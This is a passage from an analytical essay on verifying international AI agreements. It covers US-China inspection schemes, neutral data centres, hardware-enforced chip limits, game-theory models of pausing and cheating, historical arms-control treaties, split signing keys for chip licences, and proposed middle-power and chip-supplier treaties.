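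A government that accuses a rival of cheating may have to rearm, impose sanctions or leave the treaty, so it will first want evidence that its own experts collected. A third party might lack the expertise to spot a well-hidden violation, or might prefer a quiet compromise to an accusation. The rival's intelligence service might also have recruited some of the third party's staff. The inspected state may object to third-party inspectors as well, since they too would see its secrets.

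These doubts extend to technical standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can enforce rules, recall long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Chinese engineers would remember this if offered a verification chip with an American certificate, and American engineers would have similar worries about one with a Chinese certificate.

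The drawback is that nobody can settle a dispute between the two states. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to make the case. Russia denied the accusation and made some of its own. The treaty's commission could not resolve the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019, also complaining that the treaty had never bound China.

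Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of INF, START I or New START, and reports that it caught every known attempt at a serious violation. Both findings cover only known cases, so they would not include a violation that was successfully hidden.

Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control verification was, if engineers and states prepare for it. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what they run, and states would have to set up a limited system early that they could expand quickly later. The superpowers did something similar when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre.

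As in the nuclear system, the United States and China could exchange lists of data centres, give each chip an identification number, and make a fixed number of surprise visits. But the factory gate that matters most for new chips is in Taiwan, outside the control of both governments. The two sides are also far less equal than the nuclear rivals were, since the United States has most of the world's AI data-centre capacity and China has far less. If each side could make 18 visits, American inspectors would see a much larger share of China's capacity than Chinese inspectors would see of America's. Negotiators would have to choose between equal numbers of visits and equal coverage.

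Inspectors would also learn less from looking at chips than from looking at warheads. They can recognise a warhead even under a cover, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a banned model or forecasting the weather.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose a way for a state to check a computation without seeing the data involved. Suppose China wants to confirm that an American company trained a model within agreed rules. The check would have five steps.

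1. While the company trains the model in its own data centre, the hardware there produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it will no longer match if anyone alters it. Security features in the chips could produce the commitments, or devices on the network cables could.
2. The company sends the model, code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, and China sends its tests.
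3. Computers in the neutral centre compare the files with the earlier commitments. If they match, China knows that the company has supplied the real files.
4. The computers run China's tests on the files. Both sides have reviewed the code that handles them.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

China would want to keep the content of its tests secret, since the company could otherwise train a model to pass them. The United States would then worry that a supposed test was really a program for stealing the model. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run its own checks on whatever the other keeps hidden, and that difficult cases could go to human assessors. An assessor would examine the sensitive material and report only yes or no, perhaps with a flag visible from outside. Assessors would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or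 AI companies for some years. Stricter rules would have them live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

The centre's location matters because a host government can seize a building on its territory. Beijing would worry about a centre in the United States, and Washington about one in China. Harack and colleagues therefore favour putting it in a third state that is not closely aligned with either. Both rivals would guard the centre, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed, and each might keep the right to destroy the computers' memory if it suspected an attack. The third state would only host the centre and would not judge compliance, so the rivals would not have to take its word.

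The scheme covers only the computing that produces commitments. According to Harack and colleagues, how much a verifier should worry when a foolproof system covers 80% of the other side's hardware depends on the purpose of the agreement. Within the covered part, both sides would have to inspect the equipment and keep monitoring it, because an owner with physical access could tamper with it. The two sides would also disagree about timing. The state under inspection would rather hand over old data, which is less sensitive, while the verifier would want to find a violation in time to respond.

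None of this exists yet. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the network devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. They list a realistic plan for the neutral centre among the research still needed.

### Hardware that enforces limits

A neutral data centre can report that a company broke the rules, but by then the model may already exist. Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that could stop the training. A second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, would monitor what the chip does. This processor would only report in an agreement based on verification, but would also block forbidden computations in one based on rules. For example, it could halt any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed agreed safety tests.

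The processor would accept new rules only if all the participants, or a large share of them, had signed them. With two parties, this would presumably mean both. Neither could then end the limits suddenly, the way Russia ended New START inspections. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by producing new ones without the device, but this would take time, during which the other side could respond.

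Under the same arrangement, however, a state that found a secret way around the rules could refuse to sign an update that closed the gap. Its rival's chips would then remain restricted while its own were free. Rules in hardware are also limited because a processor can measure the size of a training run but often cannot determine whether someone will use the results for harm.

Each side would need to know that the other had not hidden a back door in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs ever differ. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Each bloc could also build the protective cases for the other's chips, which would give it an incentive to make cases its rival could not open. They could not safely swap the processors as well, because a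 hidden flaw might let one bloc shut down the other's chips.

Doubling the components works best with two blocs. With five mutually suspicious groups, each device might need five processors. But the number of blocs matters more here than the number of states. Aarne and Petrie expect that other countries could trust a device made by two rivals as long as they did not think the rivals were colluding.

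Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. If they took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. This sampling rate might be enough to prevent a large secret training run. It would not stop a state from stealing a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough to do so.

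### Is the race a trust dilemma?

How good these tools must be depends on how much each state wants to cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two well-informed rivals would not want to cheat on an agreement against building superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

They start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival that saw itself losing might attack before the project was finished, and the winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that cares above all about survival should therefore prefer a world where nobody builds superintelligence to a race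 it might win.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too, because 10 is more than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it does better to race, because 1 is more than 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does.

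The payoffs affect how much assurance verification must provide. If $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$. Holding back is worth more whenever $p$ is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% sure of its rival. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need to be 50% sure. With ten rivals, any one of which could spoil the agreement by racing, a state would need to be about 80% sure of each, even with the original payoffs.

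Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. The United States would then build. But if inspections brought the chance of China building it below 10%, by the same reasoning it would hold back.

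The argument depends on governments seeing the dangers this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-state model to examine when they would. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes. If governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause without any assurance. If they consider it less bad, both race even though a pause might leave them better off. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses and the weaker state tries to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins.

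Verification helps most in the trust dilemma, where each state only needs reassurance that the other is complying. If racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, verification must also ensure that neither state gains by cheating.

### How long a two-party pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out what that would take by modeling two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI at about the point where the leader's systems can automate machine-learning engineering, and they plan to pause for 36 months. During the pause, they continue safety research and keep adding chips.

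If the follower cheats while the leader stays paused, it takes 12 months to catch up in Gan's model, rather than the six one might expect. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, but its progress slows as it closes the gap and has fewer left to absorb. The 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

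The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats, because compute doubles every six months in the model and a secret project launched later has more chips. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts in month 24 catches up in 5.7.

Gan then assigns values to the possible outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then gets

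$$\text{both pause: } (1-0.1)(1+2)-0.2 = 2.5$$

$$\text{both race: } (1-0.4)(1+2)-0.8 = 1.0$$

$$\text{successful breakout: } (1-0.2)(1+4)-0.8 = 3.2$$

The victim of a successful breakout gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state gets 3.2 from cheating on a trusting rival but only 2.5 from cooperating.

Let $m$ be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month that inspectors would detect a secret programme if there were one. If the response window is $w$ months, they catch the cheat in time with probability

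$$1-e^{-mw}$$

A country caught in time ends up in an ordinary race, worth 1.0. It will therefore comply if

$$2.5 \ge (1-e^{-mw})\times 1.0 + e^{-mw}\times 3.2$$

which rearranges to

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Monitoring also costs each country $27m$. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for more than

$$m = \frac{1.5}{27} \approx 0.056$$

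findings a month. The agreement can work only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than this. The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months long, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring would still deter a cheat, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
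|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The monitoring that deters cheating in this example would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough because a country gains only 0.7 if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. A country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting this to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the two countries are willing to pay for. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the required window would be 32 months, and the agreement could never start.

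The date also depends on other assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date falls to month 10.9. A shared commitment to safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the date to month 25.5. Gan concludes that such terms would decide whether Plan A, a proposed five-year US-China pause, lasts.

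Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, no agreement is possible. Roussel and colleagues also find that restraint is harder when rivals are nearly equal, though for a different reason.

An agreement could make the window shrink more slowly by limiting the growth of compute. Aarne and Petrie think states could cap the total compute in data centres by tracking the chip supply chain, without any special hardware. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so freezing that capacity completely would keep the window at 12 months.

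Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, and several of the assumptions favour agreement. The model has no false alarms, which in reality could restart the race for no reason. Monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, so the model leaves out the transparency-security trade-off. The agreement also works only if the leader is willing to restart the race when it catches the follower cheating. When Gan replaces the catastrophe risks above with the much higher ones from the model's own simulations, a race looks so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused. Its threat to restart is then not credible for the first six months, and the agreement is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

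Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. Gan treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in the simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first. If Katzke and Futerman are right that successful cheating is worth less than mutual restraint, the two states would need only enough monitoring to reassure each other, and none to deter cheating.

The model has no third states, so nobody else can catch up during the pause, rent chips to a cheating party or host a secret project. An outsider that kept developing AI would make the pause less valuable to both parties. If the outsider raised the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 15%, the agreement would end around month 8 under the same formulas.

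### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The United States and China have no agreement to inspect each other's AI systems. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was not a treaty and provided no way to check either side's command systems.

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,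 The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" is looser than the earlier statement's "control". Bessent did not describe a way to check this, or say whether the dialogue had met or the two sides had exchanged testing methods.

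The incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel resembles the notifications under New START, but the United States and Russia could check those against satellite images and inspectors' reports. China and the United States have not agreed on a way for either to discover an incident that the other conceals.

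Baker's history offers some encouragement, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. But competition continues alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

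## Small groups: inspection quotas, shared keys and the states left outside

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI hardware, but it would leave out the countries that supply the chips and those that might catch up during a pause. A small group could include the most important of these countries without negotiating with every state. Xie and colleagues project that a US-China agreement would cover 78% of AI data-centre capacity in 2030. Adding the eight next-largest markets would raise that to 93%, and the remaining 180 or so states would hold the other 7%.

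Chip supply is even more concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) places the key companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

An agreement among a few states can cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, but it may not cover most of the risk. Naím's method of inviting the states with the largest share of a problem suits greenhouse gases, because each tonne adds a little to the harm. It suits AI less well, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a country with 1% of the world's chips had trained it.

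### Five navies and no inspectors

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Together they had nearly all the modern ones, because Germany had lost its fleet after the First World War.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), listed by name the 70 capital ships that its five parties could keep. It limited total replacement tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties had to sink their surplus ships, scrap them or turn them into targets, but none had the right to inspect another's fleet.

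The parties could do without inspectors because they had few ships to count, and a battleship spends years in a shipyard where foreigners can see it. A ship's weight was much harder to judge from outside, and states cheated on it. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes extensive cheating and calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits. An AI agreement without inspectors would probably have the same weakness, because states can use satellites to count large data centres but not to see what the chips inside are computing.

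The five navies also competed in cruisers, because the treaty did not limit how many they could build as long as each was no more than 10,000 tons and had guns no larger than 8 inches. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes how Japan and Britain shifted their building to cruisers, and how Japan designed its own as substitutes for battleships. Similarly, if an AI agreement capped only the largest training runs, developers might put more compute into running models.

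The treaty's rules on outsiders closely resemble today's controls on chip exports. Countries such as Brazil, Argentina and Chile had bought their battleships from British and American yards, so the five members could limit outsiders' navies by limiting their own sales. Members could not build an outsider a ship that exceeded the treaty's size limits, and they had to tell one another when they signed a contract to build a warship for an outsider and when they laid the keel. They also could not give or sell their own warships to a foreign navy. These rules worked only while outsiders depended on the members' shipyards, just as chip controls depend on a few factories.

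Costlow argues that American shipbuilding capacity persuaded Britain and Japan to negotiate. Japan's naval leaders wanted 70% of American tonnage but accepted 60% because they thought they would lose a shipbuilding race. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, which ended the treaty for all five parties at the end of 1936. The United States might use its lead in data centres to win unequal limits on AI, but a party that accepts them out of weakness may leave when it grows stronger.

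### Inspection quotas

Small groups that use inspectors have to decide who may inspect whom, and how often. Two European treaties did this with quotas. A passive quota is the number of inspections a state must accept, and an active quota is the number it may carry out.

The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, 22 states in all, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It gave the two alliances equal limits on tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's passive quota as a percentage of its "objects of verification", roughly the regiments, airfields and depots that held these weapons. The percentage changed over time:

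| Period | Passive quota | For a state with 200 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 40 inspections |
| Three years of reductions | 10% a year | 20 a year |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 40 inspections |
| Afterwards | 15% a year | 30 a year |

The two 120-day periods had higher quotas because the parties were checking the initial declarations in the first and the results of the reductions in the second. The quota could be lower during the reductions, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, because inspectors could also watch the destruction of weapons, and those visits did not count toward the quota.

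No single state could use more than half of another's passive quota in a year, so a rival could make at most 15 of the 30 visits in the example. The host could not refuse a visit to a declared object. In the final period, up to 23% of the visits (six in the example) could be challenge inspections of areas where the host had declared nothing. The host could refuse these, which made the treaty weakest at finding undeclared sites.

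Each alliance divided its active quotas among its members. A state could also inspect another member of its alliance up to five times a year, and these inspections counted against the host's passive quota. Without this limit, a host's allies could have filled its quota with easy inspections and kept its rivals out.

Under a quota of this kind, the number of visits does not depend on the number of parties. If inspectors visited 15% of the 391 AI facilities projected for 2030, they would make about 59 visits a year, whether the agreement had five parties or 190. The nearly 74,000 visits calculated earlier assumed that every party would inspect every facility abroad.

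The disadvantage is low coverage. With random visits and a 15% quota, a particular site has a 15% chance of a visit within one year and a 56% chance within five. This may be enough for tanks, since a state needs many regiments to invade. For AI, a single site can matter, and the quota, like New START's, could miss it. In Gan's two-country model, inspectors had to catch about 32% of breakouts within 12 months to deter cheating at the start of a pause. Even if every visit to the right site exposed the cheating, a 15% quota would be too low, and inspectors would need to visit about a third of the sites, or about 130 a year.

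By the end of 2008, the parties to the CFE treaty had nevertheless carried out some 6,000 inspections and given up more than 52,000 pieces of equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

The weakness of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was that it divided Europe into two alliances, one of which dissolved before the treaty took effect. As Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the parties agreed in 1999 to replace the alliance limits with national ones, but NATO members would not ratify the change until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile, former Warsaw Pact members joined NATO. Russia stopped accepting inspections in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023, after which NATO members suspended it. An AI agreement that assigned inspections or votes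 to an American bloc and a Chinese bloc could have the same problem if a state changed sides.

Russia's suspension of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) treaty did not immediately end inspections for everyone, whereas its refusal of inspections under New START did. From 2011 NATO members stopped applying the CFE treaty to Russia but continued to apply it to the other parties. A group can therefore keep its inspectors and procedures working after one member stops taking part, although CFE inspectors could no longer visit the army that worried most of the member states.

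### Allies and rivals

The Open Skies treaty, signed in 1992, allowed its parties to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. The *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* annex gave the United States a passive quota of 42, meaning it had to accept up to 42 flights a year. Russia and Belarus, which acted as one party, also had a quota of 42. Germany, Britain and France had 12 each, and Portugal had two. Under the *Treaty on Open Skies*, a state's total active quota, the number of flights it could make, could not exceed its passive quota. No state could take more than half of another's passive quota. Spain, for example, had to accept four flights, so any one state could make at most two, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

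The first distribution of flights shows which states wanted to watch which. At that stage each party had to accept up to 75% of its passive quota. Russia and Belarus could receive 31 flights and were assigned 28, including eight from the United States. The United States could also receive 31, but only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over it, and they took four. NATO members took flights only over former Warsaw Pact states. Hungary and Romania, which had until recently been allies, each took a flight over the other.

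Groups of allies and groups containing rivals therefore need different kinds of verification. Allies don't need to check one another much. They mostly need to watch outsiders and make sure no member leaks chips or models to them. In a group containing rivals, members must both watch outsiders and be able to inspect each other closely.

Alliances can reduce the number of inspection relations in a small group. If five states all inspect each other, there are 20 relations, counting each direction separately. If three are allies on one side and two are allies on the other, and allies do not inspect each other, 12 remain. If each side sends a joint team, there are only two, as in a bilateral agreement.

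Joint teams also reduce the number of visits. Several states could share an Open Skies flight, which counted against each state's active quota but only once against the host's passive quota, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. All the parties could also take part in examining each new type of aircraft and its sensors. Experts from every party could likewise attend one examination of a power sensor or network tap used in AI inspections, instead of holding twenty separate ones.

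A host state has less control over who sees inspection results when the agreement covers a group of states. After the United States left Open Skies in November 2020, Russia demanded that the remaining parties promise not to give it data from flights over Russia. Sixteen European states rejected this demand, and Russia left in December 2021. China might raise the same objection if a US ally inspected its data centres, even under an agreement that did not include the United States.

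Those two departures left the treaty with 32 of its 34 parties but removed much of its purpose. Almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, as Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. The remaining NATO members do not fly over each other.

### Shared keys for chip licences

Inspection quotas limit how much each state can see. A group that could switch chips off would also have to decide who controlled the switch.

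Suppose an AI chip works only with a current licence, a file that lists the chip, the permitted use and an expiry date. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, and the chip stores a matching public key that can check signatures but not produce them. Whoever holds the secret key could therefore shut down every licensed chip, including those of rivals, by refusing to renew their licences. Belfield lists control by several parties among the features that future chips could have.

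The simplest way to share control is to give each state its own key and program the chip to count signatures. Another is to split a single key into shares. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To let any three of five states recover a secret number, such as 7, somebody picks a curve that has the value 7 at zero:

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$$

The five states receive the values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three states can work out the secret. The first three, for example, calculate

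$$3 \times 12 - 3 \times 21 + 34 = 7$$

Many different curves pass through the same two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret. With newer methods, states can produce a joint signature without ever assembling the whole key, so none of them has a chance to copy it.

The group must choose how many signatures to require. Suppose each of five keyholders is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the chance that a licence can issue at a given moment is

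$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

The figure for any three of the five is the chance that three, four or five are available:

$$10(0.95)^3(0.05)^2 + 5(0.95)^4(0.05) + (0.95)^5 \approx 99.9\%$$

| Signatures required | Chance that a licence can issue | Refusals needed to block it | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 1 | 5 |

If all five states must sign a licence, any one of them can block it, but if three signatures are enough, three states can overrule the other two. In a group of three American allies and two Chinese ones, the larger side could license its own chips and refuse the other side's. Requiring four signatures would prevent this, because at least one state from each side would have to agree, and the group could still issue a licence 97.7% of the time.

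The group could also give particular states a veto. If it required signatures from the United States, China and any one of three other states, it could issue a licence about 90% of the time. That availability, and the protection for the two rivals, would be the same as with only two keyholders. The other three states would mainly prevent the rivals from making a private deal.

These figures assume that keyholders are absent only by accident, such as when a computer fails. Chip owners could cope with accidents by renewing early. If all five keyholders had to sign but could try on three separate days, the chance of success would rise from 77% to almost 99%, provided the failures on different days were unrelated. Retrying would not help if a government had decided to refuse. Unanimity also becomes less practical as a group grows, since twenty keyholders would all be available only 36% of the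 time.

States that share keys still need inspections, because a keyholder has to find out what a data centre is doing before deciding whether to sign. The keys also cannot control older chips, which run without a licence.

### A treaty of middle powers

So far each small group has included at least one of the leading AI states. One proposed treaty would instead start with middle powers, meaning states too weak to win an AI race alone. They would work together to try to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

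Its drafters call the alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will win the race, keep control of its AI and then respect its ally's sovereignty. They think most middle powers would do better to stop the race.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. States could therefore say they were willing to join without confronting a superpower before they had any leverage. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have roughly 30% of world output but less than 10% of the population. To reach the population threshold, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil. The threshold is not based on chips or factories, so the treaty could take effect without Taiwan or the Netherlands.

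Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. The treaty would also list red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. If an outsider crossed one, all members would respond, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

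The proposal relies for verification on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers chip clusters, chip production, the use of chips and restricted research. These checks would work among members, and a superpower would accept them if it joined. Until then, the members could inspect at most the 22% of projected 2030 capacity outside the United States and China. To judge whether a superpower had crossed a red line, they would have to use satellites, spies, trade records and whistleblowers. The penalties become harsher as research becomes more dangerous, so the members would need their strongest evidence about the superpowers' most dangerous research, to which they would have the least access.

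Critics object that a superpower could break up the group by dealing with its members separately. It might offer one government chips or a trade deal and threaten another with tariffs. The members would have promised to share the costs of retaliation, but each could do better by accepting a good offer early. The chip restrictions depend especially on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If each had a 90% chance of resisting a separate offer, the chance that all four would resist would be about 66%. The real chance may be lower because all four rely on the United States for their defence.

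A supporter of the treaty has replied that members could impose heavy penalties on any that defected, and thinks governments would be hard to bribe if they believed that a race could end in human extinction, or at best in the United States absorbing their country. That seems right for governments that are already convinced, but the treaty needs a fifth of the world's population on its side. The drafters also concede that timing is critical. Once a superpower thinks it is close to superintelligence, it may accept almost any economic loss for a chance to win.

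Forethought, a research organisation, recommends nearly the opposite. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China, because helping would give them bargaining power. The middle powers would then need to verify that the United States kept its promises to share the benefits, which would be difficult after it had won.

Middle powers might also develop advanced AI together. Members could easily watch a joint project, because they would run it, but they would still have to check that nobody had copied the model or started a secret project at home. They could split the key to the model so that no government could run it alone. Belfield estimates that one leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, nearly half the AI capacity that Xie and colleagues project outside the United States and China. A middle-power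 project might therefore be limited to smaller models. The project also would not reassure outsiders, who would have no right to inspect it.

### A club of chip suppliers

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give the chip-supplying states a larger role. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not follow common safety rules. A new international agency would help decide whether a country was complying. A country that broke the rules could regain access by correcting the problem.

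The members would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record each sale in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check suppliers at random to see whether the chips had gone where the registry showed. Inspectors would not verify until later whether the owners were using the chips safely. Later chips might also report their location or require licences from several parties. In the last stage, countries outside the agency would lose access.

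The agreement could work with few members because the suppliers are all American allies or partners. Belfield also argues that withholding chips is effective because a buyer cannot stockpile them, since new generations come out so quickly that old chips soon cannot compete. The argument is persuasive while the leading states keep advancing. But if they have agreed to stop, an outsider only needs to reach a fixed level, and its old chips become more useful as algorithms improve.

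Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, but in 2024 described the known diversion as relatively small and insignificant. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which makes that description harder to accept. The six companies' reports would also leave out chips Huawei makes in China.

Two other objections concern the states outside the club. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent rules the suppliers wrote. China might see the agreement as hostile, although Belfield replies that it would at least give China a way to regain access to chips it cannot buy now. Another problem is enforcing the rules on the United States, a member that has most of the world's AI capacity. The other members would have to be willing to withhold parts or chips from their most powerful ally.

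The network of AI safety institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, includes the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Its members compare methods for testing models and have run joint tests. This gives them practice in agreeing on what a test result means, which any verification system would need. They do not check whether member states keep their promises. Belfield hopes the network could grow into an inspection agency, but its governments would have to give it the power to inspect.

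The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its members promise to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and India and the United Arab Emirates joined in early 2026. The declaration is non-binding and provides for no inspections. It sets no limits on members' AI, so they currently have nothing to verify about one another's models, though they could one day use the same cooperation to trace chips.

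### How soon could an outsider overtake the group?

A small group that holds back can always worry about the next state in line. The worry depends on five premises:

1. The members stop at some level of capability.
2. An outsider keeps going.
3. The outsider has, or can get, the chips, electricity and engineers to reach that level.
4. The members cannot stop it.
5. Once it gets there, the members cannot restart in time to prevent it from gaining a decisive lead.

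If all five are true, holding back gives the lead to the outsider.

The members may not stop developing AI completely. If the agreement only required safety tests, they would continue to advance, and an outsider would have to advance faster to catch up. An outsider that fears losing control of superintelligence may be glad that the leaders have paused, and may choose to stop too. But the group cannot count on that, and if there are several capable outsiders, any one of them could continue and catch up.

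How long the outsider needs depends mainly on its compute. On the trends described earlier, its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year while better algorithms cut the compute it needs threefold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 7.5 each year. If the outsider starts with $1/D$ of the compute it needs, it catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln D}{\ln 7.5}$$

years. If the group cuts off new chips completely, only the algorithms help, and 7.5 becomes 3. If members also stop their own research, algorithms may improve more slowly, since much of the recent progress came from their laboratories. The last column assumes half the usual pace, or about 1.7-fold a year.

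| Outsider's compute at the start | With new chips | Without new chips | Without new chips, and with slower algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of what it needs | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| A hundredth | 2.3 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| A thousandth | 3.4 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |

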